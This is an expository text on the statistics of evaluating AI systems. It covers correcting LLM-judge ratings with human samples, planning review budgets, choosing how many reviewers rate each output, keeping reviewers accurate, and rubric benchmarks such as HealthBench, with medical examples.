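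Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects in general to replacing human raters with a model judge. Agreement varies with what the judge is rating. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. An average would hide the dimensions on which they barely agree. Teams also rarely justify the size of their validation sample, and a judge can agree with people while responding to something other than the quality being rated, such as an answer's length. Finally, once a judge passes validation, the team discards the human ratings and reports only the judge's, including any bias in them.

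That bias can be large even when agreement is high. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 95% of outputs can be wrong about the failure rate by five percentage points. If it reports 5% failures, the true rate could be from 0 to 10%. The true rate would be 0% if every output it flagged was acceptable, and 10% if every output it flagged was a failure but it missed just as many.

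Bias can also put systems in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which GPT-4 is 84% accurate. They then graded Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it made by correcting its mistakes. The better versions scored worse because the answer key counted a corrected answer as wrong whenever Claude's original mistake matched GPT-4's.

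### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Kim's alternative is two-stage sampling. In the first stage the judge rates all *N* outputs, and in the second people rate a random part of them. Write *G*ᵢ for the judge's rating of output *i* and *H*ᵢ for the human rating, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Let πᵢ be the chance that people review the output, and let *S*ᵢ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The estimated failure rate is

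estimate = (1/*N*) Σ [*G*ᵢ + (*S*ᵢ/πᵢ)(*H*ᵢ − *G*ᵢ)]

The first term averages the judge's ratings. For each output that people reviewed, the second term adds the human rating minus the judge's rating, divided by the output's chance of being reviewed. An output with a one-in-ten chance of review counts ten times because it represents ten such outputs. Over many repetitions *S*ᵢ averages πᵢ, so *S*ᵢ/πᵢ averages 1. On average, the judge's rating therefore cancels out and leaves *H*ᵢ, even if the judge is inaccurate.

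A made-up example with four outputs shows the cancellation. Two of the outputs are bad, so the true failure rate is 50%. The judge passes both and fails one good output, so it reports 25%. The team can afford one human review and is twice as likely to choose the output that the judge failed as each of the others.

| Output | Judge | Human | Chance of review | Estimate if people review this output |
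|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 20% | 25% + 125% = 150% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 40% | 25% − 62.5% = −37.5% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20% | 25% + 0% = 25% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 20% | 25% + 125% = 150% |

Weighting each estimate by its probability gives 30% − 15% + 5% + 30% = 50%, which is the true rate. The individual estimates are absurd because one review is far too few and the judge is very inaccurate. An inaccurate judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

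Statisticians call this a doubly robust estimator. In most problems with missing data, such an estimator is valid if the analyst has correctly modelled either the missing values or the chance that each value is missing. Here the team itself sets the chance that each item is reviewed, so the second condition always holds. Prediction-powered inference uses the same correction, with a small set of human ratings and a large set of model ratings. It also works for scores that combine several ratings. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to search, where people rate single documents but the team wants a score for each query. The paper tests the method on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two systems.

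A more realistic case is the team that reviews 500 of its 10,000 daily outputs. Suppose 5% of the 10,000, or 500 outputs, are failures. The judge catches 400 of them but also fails 475 good outputs, so its ratings alone would give a failure rate of 8.75%. The correction removes the bias, but the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the team used only the 500 human ratings.

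The team can solve this by giving the judge less weight, replacing *G*ᵢ with λ*G*ᵢ in both places, where λ is usually between 0 and 1. The estimate stays unbiased because the judge's ratings still cancel out on average, and with λ at 0 only the human ratings count. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's ratings follow the human ones. In this example it is about 0.45, which lowers the margin to 1.6 points. Without the judge, the team would need about 730 human reviews to get the same margin.

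### How many human reviews are enough

Kim turns the variance of this estimator into a formula for planning a study. Let *n*\* be the number of human reviews the team would need without a judge, and *n* the number it needs with one. If every output has the same chance of review, π = *n*/*N*, then

1/*n*\* = (1/*N*) [1 + ((1 − π)/π)(1 − ρ²)]

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions the team makes from the judge's ratings. It is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge explains, and the team's estimate of it from earlier data is *R*². Solving for *n* gives

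*n* = *N*(1 − ρ²) / (*N*/*n*\* − ρ²)

Suppose a team needs the precision of 200 human ratings and *R*² is 0.70. It needs 65 human reviews with 2,000 judge ratings, or 92 with 400. Adding judge ratings helps less and less, because people still have to supply the information missing from the judge's ratings. This means *n* can't fall below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

An *R*² of 0.70 is optimistic for much medical work. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, whereas the median in the healthcare review described earlier was 0.69. The table applies Kim's formula to the range of correlations in that review, for a team that has 2,000 judge ratings and needs the precision of 200 human ratings.

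| Correlation with experts | *R*² | Human reviews needed | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (lowest in the review) | 0.16 | 171 | 168 |
| 0.69 (median) | 0.48 | 110 | 105 |
| 0.84 (Kim's example) | 0.70 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.94 (highest) | 0.88 | 26 | 23 |

Even the weakest judge saves some work, so a judge that would fail a replacement test can still be worth running.

A team can also review a larger share of outputs where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. In one of Kim's examples there are two groups of 500 outputs, and the judge explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in the first and 30% in the second. The best plan needs 94 reviews, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. By the same formula, reviewing both groups at a single rate would take about 101 reviews for the same precision, so careful allocation saves only about seven. The saving is much larger compared with a plan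 that needs 195 reviews, 150 in the first group and 45 in the second, because that plan puts most of the reviews where the judge predicts human ratings best. Across the cases Kim tried, the best plan saved at most 12.9% over a single rate, and only when the gap between the groups was very large. For many teams a simple random sample will be good enough.

The main risk is that the pilot study overestimates *R*². If a team plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, its 65 reviews give the precision of about 126 human ratings, not 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value. The pilot also takes expert time. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues work out how many human ratings a team needs to measure a judge's agreement with people. They made that measurement up to 41% more precise by choosing which outputs people rate instead of picking them at random.

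Kim's method also takes the human ratings as correct. If reviewers share a blind spot, the correction moves the judge's average towards their mistake.

### How much to spend on people

Kim's formula leaves open how to divide a budget between judge and people. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best division. Let *c* be the price of a judge rating as a fraction of the price of a human one. Let *V* be the variance of the human ratings, and *E* the average squared difference between the judge's rating and the human one. The share of outputs that people should review is

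*p* = √[*c* × *E* / (*V* − *E*)]

Suppose the judge costs 1% as much as a person and its squared error is 40% of the variance. Then *p* = √(0.01 × 0.4/0.6), or about 8%. The cost of reaching a given precision, relative to using people alone, is

(*p* + *c*) × (1 − *E*/*V* + (*E*/*V*)/*p*) = 0.092 × 5.5 ≈ 0.50

At $15 per review, the price in the earlier cost example, 500 human reviews cost $7,500. The team could get the same precision by having the judge rate about 2,750 outputs at 15 cents each and people review about 225 of them. This would cost about $3,800, nearly 90% of it for the human reviews.

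Using people only is the best plan when the judge's error *E* exceeds *V*/(1 + *c*), which is 99% of the variance *V* at these prices. This standard is demanding when failures are rare, because *V* is then small. With a 5% failure rate, *V* is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the cut-off is about 0.047. For pass/fail ratings, *E* is the share of outputs on which the judge and people disagree. The judge in the running example disagrees with people on 5.75% of outputs, so its error is above the cut-off despite its 94% agreement.

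Calibration can make such a judge worth using. Of the 875 outputs it fails, 400 (46%) are real failures, as are 100 (1.1%) of the 9,125 it passes. If the team uses 0.46 and 0.011 as the judge's ratings in place of 1 and 0, the squared error falls to 67% of the variance. The best share of outputs for people to review is then about 14%, and the same precision costs about a quarter less than with people alone.

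Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive an active version, in which each output's chance of review is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output. People always review the most uncertain outputs. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every output has some chance of review and the team divides each reviewed output's contribution by that chance. This version is designed to estimate the failure rate more precisely, and a team that wants to stop harmful outputs would choose which outputs to review differently.

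Active sampling helps only if the judge's errors cluster in outputs that the team can identify in advance. It can backfire when the judge gives a wrong rating with high confidence. If such an output had a 1% chance of review and people find the error, it gets a weight of 100 in the correction.

In tests on real data, the gains depended on what the team knew beforehand. One test estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. With settings carried over from comparisons of other models, active sampling reached a typical error of five percentage points for about 40% of the baseline cost. But the expensive rater was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the result doesn't show how many human ratings the method saves.

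Another test used human ratings of whether an answer was correct and whether its source supported it. The researchers had no earlier ratings to work from, so they paid for ratings of all of the first 200 examples to learn how good the judge was. Active sampling and sampling at a fixed rate both did better than the expensive rater alone, but active sampling was only slightly better than the fixed rate. Simulated sampling with perfect knowledge of the judge's errors often did much better, so the weak point was the judge's estimate of its own uncertainty. A fixed rate is a good starting point for a team working on a new task.

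People have to keep rating a sample even as the model judge improves. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the chance of human review could shrink towards zero with a perfect judge, but not with a real one.

### The factor-of-two limit

Kim's floor means that a judge can reduce the number of human reviews by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues derive the same limit and prove that, for pass/fail ratings and a simple random sample, no other unbiased method that uses only the two sets of ratings can beat it. They also show that the limit is low for the newest systems. If the judge is no more accurate than the system it rates, meaning that it agrees with people on no more outputs than the system gets right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the team can save at most half of its human reviews.

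In the running example, the system fails on 500 of 10,000 outputs, so a judge no more accurate than the system makes at least 500 mistakes. A judge that passed every output would make exactly 500. Each real failure the judge catches removes one mistake, so to keep the total at 500 or more, it must also raise at least one false alarm per catch. Therefore, at most half of the outputs it marks as failures are real failures.

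Call that share *P*. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches, and *g* the share of all outputs that it fails. For a judge that does better than chance,

ρ² = [(*P* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)] × [(*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*)]

The first factor never exceeds *P*, which is at most a half, and the second never exceeds 1. The judge in the example has a *P* of 0.46 and a ρ² of 0.33, so even with unlimited judge ratings it could save only a third of the human reviews.

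In Kim's example, 65 reviews replace 200, a saving of more than two thirds. The two results are compatible because Kim takes *R*² as given, while Dorner and colleagues work out which values a judge can reach. Their more general limit is that if the judge makes a fraction *e* as many mistakes as the system, it can reduce the number of reviews needed by at most a factor of 2/*e*. For pass/fail ratings, an *R*² of 0.70 therefore requires the judge to make at most 60% as many mistakes as the system. If the system fails on 5% of outputs, the judge can be wrong on no more than 3%.

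The limit assumes that human ratings are pass or fail, so it does not rule out an *R*² of 0.70 on a five-point quality scale. It also assumes a uniformly random sample, although in tests that sampled different groups at different rates, the saving over comparable human-only sampling still rarely exceeded a factor of two. Most importantly, it assumes that judging is about as hard as the task itself. Checking a prescription against a list of known interactions is easier than choosing a treatment, and a judge might do it far more reliably than the system under test. A large, strong judge can also save more when it rates a smaller, cheaper system.

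In experiments on MMLU, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 replaced experts in comparing chatbot answers. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped, but not enough to exceed the limit for systems as good as the judge. These models are now old, but the limit still applies to better judges if the systems they rate have improved just as much. A hospital that uses the best available model to advise patients will struggle to find a judge that is clearly better.

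### Correcting from known error rates

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, corrects the judge's total without comparing ratings output by output. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. People first rate a calibration set, from which the team estimates *s*, the share of failures that the judge catches, and *a*, the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails. If the judge fails a share *g* of all outputs, then *g* = *sf* + *a*(1 − *f*), and solving for the true failure rate gives

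*f* = (*g* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

In the running example this is (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, the correct rate.

The formula is more accurate than subtracting a fixed gap when the failure rate changes after people have rated the calibration set. Suppose the rate doubles to 10%. The judge now fails 12.5% of outputs, and the formula correctly gives 10%. Subtracting the old gap between judge and people, 3.75 points, would give 8.75%. But the formula works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If a system update introduces a kind of failure that the judge misses, *s* falls without anyone noticing. Having people rate a new sample in each period protects against changes in both the failure rate and the judge's error rates.

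The disadvantage is noise, because dividing by *s* − *a* magnifies every error in the estimates. In a random sample of 500 outputs with a 5% failure rate, only about 25 are failures, so the team knows *s* only to within about 16 percentage points. For the judge in the running example, with 10,000 judge ratings and 500 human reviews, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average estimate (true rate 5%) | 95% margin of error |
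|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 8.75% | ±0.6 points |
| People alone | 5% | ±1.9 points |
| Judge plus full human correction | 5% | ±2.1 points |
| Judge plus correction, with λ = 0.45 | 5% | ±1.6 points |
| Correction from error rates | 5% | ±2.8 points |

The estimate from the judge alone has the narrowest margin of error, but it is the only wrong one. Lee and colleagues also calculate how accurate a judge must be for error-rate correction to do better than people alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right about 85% of the time when half of all outputs are failures, and about 96% of the time when 5% are. The method is therefore least useful for systems that rarely fail, unless the team can collect many more examples of failures for its calibration set.

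A test on Chatbot Arena used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction removed most of the bias for all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Several judges at different prices

A team may have a choice of judges, from a small model that costs almost nothing to a large one that reasons at length. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to this case. The method first estimates how closely the reference ratings and the judges' ratings correlate with one another, using a set of outputs that have all of them. An optimisation then determines how many further outputs each judge or combination of judges should rate, and how much weight each should get.

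They tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes, errors in mathematical solutions, and the factual accuracy of biographies, with 250 reference ratings in each case. The method had lower error than any single judge or fixed combination of judges at every budget they tried. It relied on the cheapest judge when the budget was small and added the expensive ones as the budget grew. But more expensive judges were not always better. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked human votes no better than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so using Pro alone was never the best choice. On the mathematical solutions, longer reasoning made a judge's ratings follow the reference ratings more closely but did not generally make them less biased.

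Extra judges help only as far as they add information, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. In these tests, the extra budget paid only for more judge ratings, while the number of reference ratings stayed at 250. Kim's floor still applies, but ρ² now measures how much of the variation all the judges together can explain. If that is 60%, 250 human reviews can never be worth more than 625, however much the team spends on judges.

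## How many reviewers per output, and which reviewers

However good a model judge is, people still have to rate a sample of outputs, and the team must decide how many reviewers should rate each one. If the team can pay for 1,000 ratings, reviewers could rate 1,000 outputs once each, which covers more of what the system does, or 200 outputs five times each, which gives a more reliable rating of each output. The right choice depends on whether the team wants an average score, a decision about each output or a comparison between systems.

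### Estimating an average

Let *N* be the number of outputs and *K* the number of ratings each one gets. Write σ_b² for the variance between outputs, which is how much their true quality differs, and σ_w² for the variance within an output, which is how much ratings of the same output differ. If the ratings are independent, the estimated average quality has a variance of

(σ_b² + σ_w²/*K*) / *N*

Extra ratings per output shrink only the second term, while extra outputs shrink both. Suppose reviewers are noisy, with σ_b² = 1 and σ_w² = 4. Rating 1,000 outputs once each gives a variance of 5/1,000, or a standard error of 0.071 points. Rating 200 outputs five times each gives 1.8/200, or 0.095 points. One rating per output gives the smaller standard error here, and does so for any values of the two variances as long as only ratings cost money.

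For a deployed system that is nearly true, because the outputs already exist. In a benchmark, an expert may have to write each case. If an output costs *c*_output to obtain and a rating costs *c*_rating, the total cost is *N*(*c*_output + *K* × *c*_rating). Multiplying the variance by the cost cancels *N* and leaves

(σ_b² + σ_w²/*K*) × (*c*_output + *K* × *c*_rating)

When this is multiplied out, one term grows with *K* (σ_b² × *c*_rating × *K*) and one falls (σ_w² × *c*_output/*K*). The product is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

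*K* = √[(*c*_output × σ_w²) / (*c*_rating × σ_b²)]

The team rounds this to a whole number, never below one. With equal costs and σ_w² = 4σ_b², the best *K* is 2, but for the same precision, two ratings per output cost only 10% less than one. Five cost 8% more than one.

The formula leaves out differences in reviewers' harshness. If four people share all the work and their harshness has a standard deviation of half a point, that alone adds a standard error of 0.25 points. Hiring more reviewers for fewer hours each reduces this error, but having the same four rate more outputs doesn't.

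### When each output needs its own verdict

A hospital deciding whether to release one answer can't rely on mistakes averaging out over 1,000 others. Suppose each reviewer is right with probability *q* and they err independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 80%, this is 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6%. A majority of five reaches 94.2%.

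Reviewers' errors are often correlated because some outputs are harder than others. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which everyone gets the same outputs right and the same ones wrong, so voting gains nothing. For a milder, more realistic case, suppose one output in ten misleads every reviewer, perhaps because the record omits the patient's kidney function, and each reviewer is right on 88.9% of the rest. Individual accuracy is still 80%, but the accuracy of a majority vote can't exceed 90%.

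| Reviewers voting | Independent errors | One output in ten misleads everyone | Everyone errs on the same outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 90% | 80% |

A third physician with the same record and training may add less than a pharmacist, or than a physician who can see the laboratory results.

Majority vote is also the wrong rule when missing a failure is much worse than raising a false alarm. If three independent reviewers each catch 80% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, a majority vote catches 89.6% of failures and stops 0.7% of good outputs. If a single objection is enough to stop an output, the three catch 99.2% of failures but also stop 14% of good outputs, which someone then has to review again. That extra review may be worthwhile for a chemotherapy dose but excessive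 for a reminder about hand cream.

Voting matters for estimating a failure rate too, because when failures are rare, reviewers wrongly flag more good outputs than they miss bad ones. If reviewers are right 80% of the time on both good and bad outputs and the true failure rate is 5%, single ratings give an estimate of 23%. A majority of three gives 14% and a majority of five gives 10%, which is still twice the true rate. The variance formula misses this bias because it assumes that reviewers are right on average. Correcting for known error rates, as a team would for a model judge, is cheaper than adding votes.

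### Panels of model judges

Extra votes from models cost so little that a team might hope to replace one expert with a large panel. How much the panel is worth depends on ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. A panel of *k* judges has about as many effective votes as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. As *k* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* tested 32 models on 3,000 items from three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item already had labels from 100 people. If a judge is wrong whenever its label differs from the most common human one, the 32 judges had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, depending on the task. An earlier analysis cited in the paper found about two effective votes in a panel of nine. By the formula, two effective votes from 32 judges imply a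 ρ of about 0.48. In the example where one output in ten misleads everyone, ρ is 0.44, which is also high enough to make most of such a panel redundant.

The paper also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion. If 60 people out of 100 choose one label and 40 another, an ideal panel would split the same way. The 32 judges came as close to the human split as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on one task, 3.4 on another and 3.75 on the third. Extrapolating to an unlimited panel raised these figures only to between 2.4 and 4.0. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 came as close to the human split as about 1.5 people would.

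The most accurate models do not make the best small panel of judges, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, researchers took the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd individually. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of the diversity of its errors rose by 25% to 56%. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items could be smaller.

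These models returned a label with no reasoning, on tasks far from medicine, so a panel of models judging clinical outputs could do better or worse. But in the comparison of clinical tools described earlier, a jury of three models agreed with the physicians' ranking of the systems no better than chance. The formula also applies to people. If clinicians' errors have a correlation of 0.2, three clinicians are equivalent to 2.1 independent reviewers, and no number of them is equivalent to more than five.

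### Comparing two systems

Dorner and Hardt study how best to spend a labelling budget on finding the better of two classifiers, which here means models that give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a message describes a crisis. They prove that with a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many items works better than taking a majority vote on each of fewer items.

A rough calculation shows why labeling more items once is better than labeling each item three times when comparing two classifiers. Suppose the better classifier is more accurate by a margin ε. A wrong label credits the wrong classifier, so if labels are right with probability *q*, the apparent margin shrinks to (2*q* − 1)ε. Taking the majority of three labels multiplies the apparent margin by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1.32 at *q* = 0.8 and never exceeds 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times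 as many items increases the margin relative to random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

That argument compares only rough bounds on the chance of choosing the wrong classifier. The full proof uses sharper results on the probability of rare events. The proof covers only large budgets, but a search of nearly five billion combinations of settings found no case where several labels per item did better than one.

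The result depends on some conditions:

- Each label is more likely to be right than wrong, and unlabelled items cost little.
- Label errors do not systematically favour the worse classifier. They could if, for example, that classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned its mistakes.
- Majority voting does not improve labels mainly where it would help the better classifier.

Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for teams that need to know a classifier's exact accuracy as well as its rank, for the reason the 23% estimate above illustrates. They recommend collecting several labels for each item in a small first batch to find out where the instructions are ambiguous.

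Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They simulated ratings that matched the patterns in real datasets, including tweets rated for offensiveness and comments rated for toxicity. In each simulation, model A's responses came from the same distribution as people's, and model B was a distorted copy of A. They tested how many items and responses per item were needed to detect that A is better. For many common measures, five to ten responses per item were not enough. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the measure, the test needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting more responses per item, up to 100, could make the result more reliable.

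The two papers address different questions. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct label and count how often a classifier matches it. Mean absolute error compares a model's average response on each item with the average human one, and a single response estimates either average poorly. Suppose people's ratings of an item vary with a standard deviation of 1, as do each model's repeated responses. Model A's true average equals the human one, and model B's is 0.3 too high. With one human rating and one response from each model per item, A appears to be 1.13 away from people and B 1.15, which is almost the same. With 25 of each, averaging removes enough noise to show the difference, and the distances are 0.23 and 0.34.

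Homan and colleagues' results support this reading. When they counted only which model came closer to people on each item, collecting more items with fewer ratings each worked better. This measure is much closer to the one Dorner and Hardt use.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used categories instead of numerical scores, found that the total can be smaller. On each of five datasets, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Measures that use the whole spread of responses gained most from extra raters.

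Both simulations assume every rating comes from a new, anonymous reviewer, so they ignore harshness and other habits that a reviewer carries from one output to the next. They also compare a near-perfect model with a distorted copy of it, which may not resemble two competing products. A team checking whether a chatbot missed a drug interaction would do better to start with one rating on each of many outputs. If the team wants to know whether the chatbot's tone suits the range of people who will use it, it should pay for many ratings of each reply.

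### Mixing experts with cheaper reviewers

The same reasoning helps a team choose between a few experts and many trainees. In Dorner and Hardt's simplest bound, the evidence from *n* single labels grows with *n*(2*q* − 1)². Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and costs $42 per judgment, the oncologist's price in the cost section, and a trainee is right 80% of the time and costs $1.33. A dollar spent on trainees then buys about 14 times as much evidence for comparing two systems as a dollar spent on experts. If the trainees were right only 55% of the time, experts would provide more evidence per dollar.

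This holds only if the trainees' mistakes don't favour one system. If trainees prefer confident answers and the worse system is the more confident one, collecting more of their ratings will only make the team more certain of the wrong result. The team needs some expert ratings to detect that.

*Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) presents Maven, a method that combines scarce expert labels with plentiful labels from crowd workers to estimate how well a model performs on a yes-or-no task. Maven is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which means that it treats the unknown quantities as linked, starts with assumptions about them and updates them together as labels come in. It can also estimate expert labels that the team never collected.

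Maven uses the ranking of the evaluated model's scores instead of the scores. One model might give its most suspicious items a score of 0.6 and another 0.99, but both rank those items at the top. Maven's running time does not grow with the size of the dataset.

On simulated and real data, Maven's estimates were less biased than those from crowd labels alone and less variable than those from expert labels alone. Meta uses it to measure models in production. An earlier abstract of the paper reports that, for one production model, Maven's estimate was indistinguishable from the expert-only estimate and equally precise, at 42% lower labelling cost. The published abstract omits that figure. Because the saving comes from one model at one company, it is a weak guide to what a hospital would save.

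Maven's estimates depend on its assumptions about how crowd and expert labels are related. The two-stage correction avoids such assumptions by giving every output a known chance of human review. The difference matters most if experts see only the outputs on which the crowd disagrees. Suppose crowd workers unanimously pass 80% of outputs, and 2% of those are failures that take medical training to recognise. These failures make up 1.6% of all outputs, and experts would never see them unless they also reviewed a small random sample of the unanimous passes, which would reveal the problem.

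The accuracy of cheap reviewers can also vary from one output to the next. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen et al., 2022) describes Theodon, an earlier Meta system that estimates a labeller's accuracy as a function of the classifier's score for the item. A worker who is reliable on obvious cases may be close to guessing on borderline ones, and a single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

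A team can also decide separately for each output whether to ask for another opinion. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how much one more expert would add, given a classifier's prediction and the experts' answers so far. The method models the correlation between experts, so a second expert who usually agrees with the first counts for less. It reduced the cost of consulting experts on two medical tasks.

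Deciding when to call in experts is difficult in such schemes. According to *Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* (2026), calling them in too late lets cheap reviewers' errors spread, while calling them in too early wastes their time. The paper also warns that ordinary confidence intervals may no longer be valid when earlier labels determine which outputs get more labels.

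### Keeping reviewers accurate

All these calculations depend on how accurate and how independent the reviewers are, and a team can influence both.

Reviewers should record their ratings before they discuss an output. If three people talk first and two defer to the most senior, the team pays three reviewers for one independent opinion. In the mammography experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI swayed even experienced radiologists, although a colleague's view might have less effect. Discussion is still useful for training. Most students in the counselling study agreed more closely with the experts after their workshop, but all of them attended, so practice alone may explain part of the gain.

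Training can wear off, so the team keeps checking reviewers with known-answer items. These are outputs whose correct rating several experts have already settled, or good outputs in which someone has planted an error. The team mixes them into the normal queue so that reviewers can't tell them apart. Suppose a reviewer sees 25 of them among 500 outputs and must get at least 22 right. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will fail this check 77% of the time, while one who is right 95% of the time will fail 3% of the time.

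About half of the known-answer items should be failures. With a 5% failure rate, typically only one of the 25 would be a failure, and a reviewer who passed everything without reading would score 96%. The test also can't reveal mistakes that the experts who set the answers would have made.

Adjudication means bringing in another reviewer to settle a disagreement. Dorner and Hardt mention a simple version, in which two people rate each output and a third rates it only if they differ. The verdict always matches that of a three-person majority, since a third vote can't overturn two that agree. With independent reviewers who are right 80% of the time, the first two disagree on 32% of outputs, so the team pays for 2.32 ratings per output on average instead of three.

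The gain is larger if the third reviewer is an expert. If two trainees review each output at $1.33 each, and an expert who is always right settles their disagreements at $42 each, the average cost is $16 per output and accuracy is 96%. Sending everything to the expert would cost $42 per output. But if one output in ten misleads both trainees, accuracy drops to 89%, because the expert never sees the outputs on which they agree and are wrong. The expert should also read a random sample of the outputs on which the trainees agree, which Utah's second physicians did not do. Adjudicators should not know who gave which rating, and they should see disputed passes as well as disputed failures.

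Known-answer items can also help a team set workload limits. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the failures among these items in their first four hours and 70% in the next two, which averages 83% over a six-hour day. Stopping after four hours would raise the rate to 90%, but the team in the cost example would need 25 reviewers a day instead of 17. Paying by the hour instead of per output also removes an incentive to rush.

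A reviewer who secretly asks a language model for the answer does more damage than a tired one, because the reviewer may then make the same errors as the model judge, and the human sample can no longer correct them. If reviewers copy 30% of their ratings from the judge in the previous section's running example, the failure rate in the human ratings rises from the true 5% to 6.1%. The judge's agreement with those ratings also rises, from 94% to 96%, so the judge appears to improve while the reference ratings get worse. If the copied ratings come from the model that wrote the outputs, the bias may favour that system, as it did when GPT-5.5 judged its own clinical answers.

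Known-answer items will expose copying if the team chooses ones that popular models get wrong. Very fast ratings and identical wording across reviewers are also warning signs, though neither proves that someone used a model. If reviewers highlight passages, as in the counselling study, an auditor can question them about what they marked. If reviewers have a good reason to use AI, such as looking up an unfamiliar drug, the team can allow it openly, but only after the reviewers have recorded a first rating without it.

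## Expert-written rubrics applied by a model: HealthBench

In the designs described so far, experts have to read new outputs every time a team tests another system. Instead, experts could write a list for each question of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, and a model could check any system's answer against it. The team then pays for the experts' time only once, and testing another system costs little more than the computing.

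HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a widely used benchmark of this kind. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The system under test writes the next reply in each conversation. A grader model, originally GPT-4.1, then takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the reply meets it.

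Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things the reply should not contain. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the reply meets, divided by the total of the positive points. Here is an invented rubric for a patient who takes lithium and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
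| Warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to toxic levels | +8 | met | not met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +5 | met | met |
| Lists symptoms of lithium poisoning that need urgent care | +4 | not met | met |
| Asks about kidney disease | +3 | met | not met |
| Says that a few days of ibuprofen are safe | −9 | not met | met |
| Score | | 16/20 = 80% | 0/20 = 0% |

The benchmark result is the average score over all conversations. An average of 80% could come from answers that are all slightly incomplete or from a mixture of perfect and dangerous ones, so it doesn't show how many answers are acceptable. This rubric also has no criterion about the dose of paracetamol, so Answer A would keep its 80% even if it recommended ten times the safe dose.

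### HealthBench Professional

A fixed set of questions becomes less useful as models improve. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and combines medical benchmarks, ran eight current models on HealthBench and dropped it because the models' scores were too close together, with a standard deviation of at most four points. It kept HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor that tests how models answer clinicians' questions about their work.

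HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that it has 1,135 physician-written criteria, about two per conversation. Its score adjusts for length because a longer answer can earn points just by mentioning more things. The grader in InclusionMed's tests was GPT-5.4.

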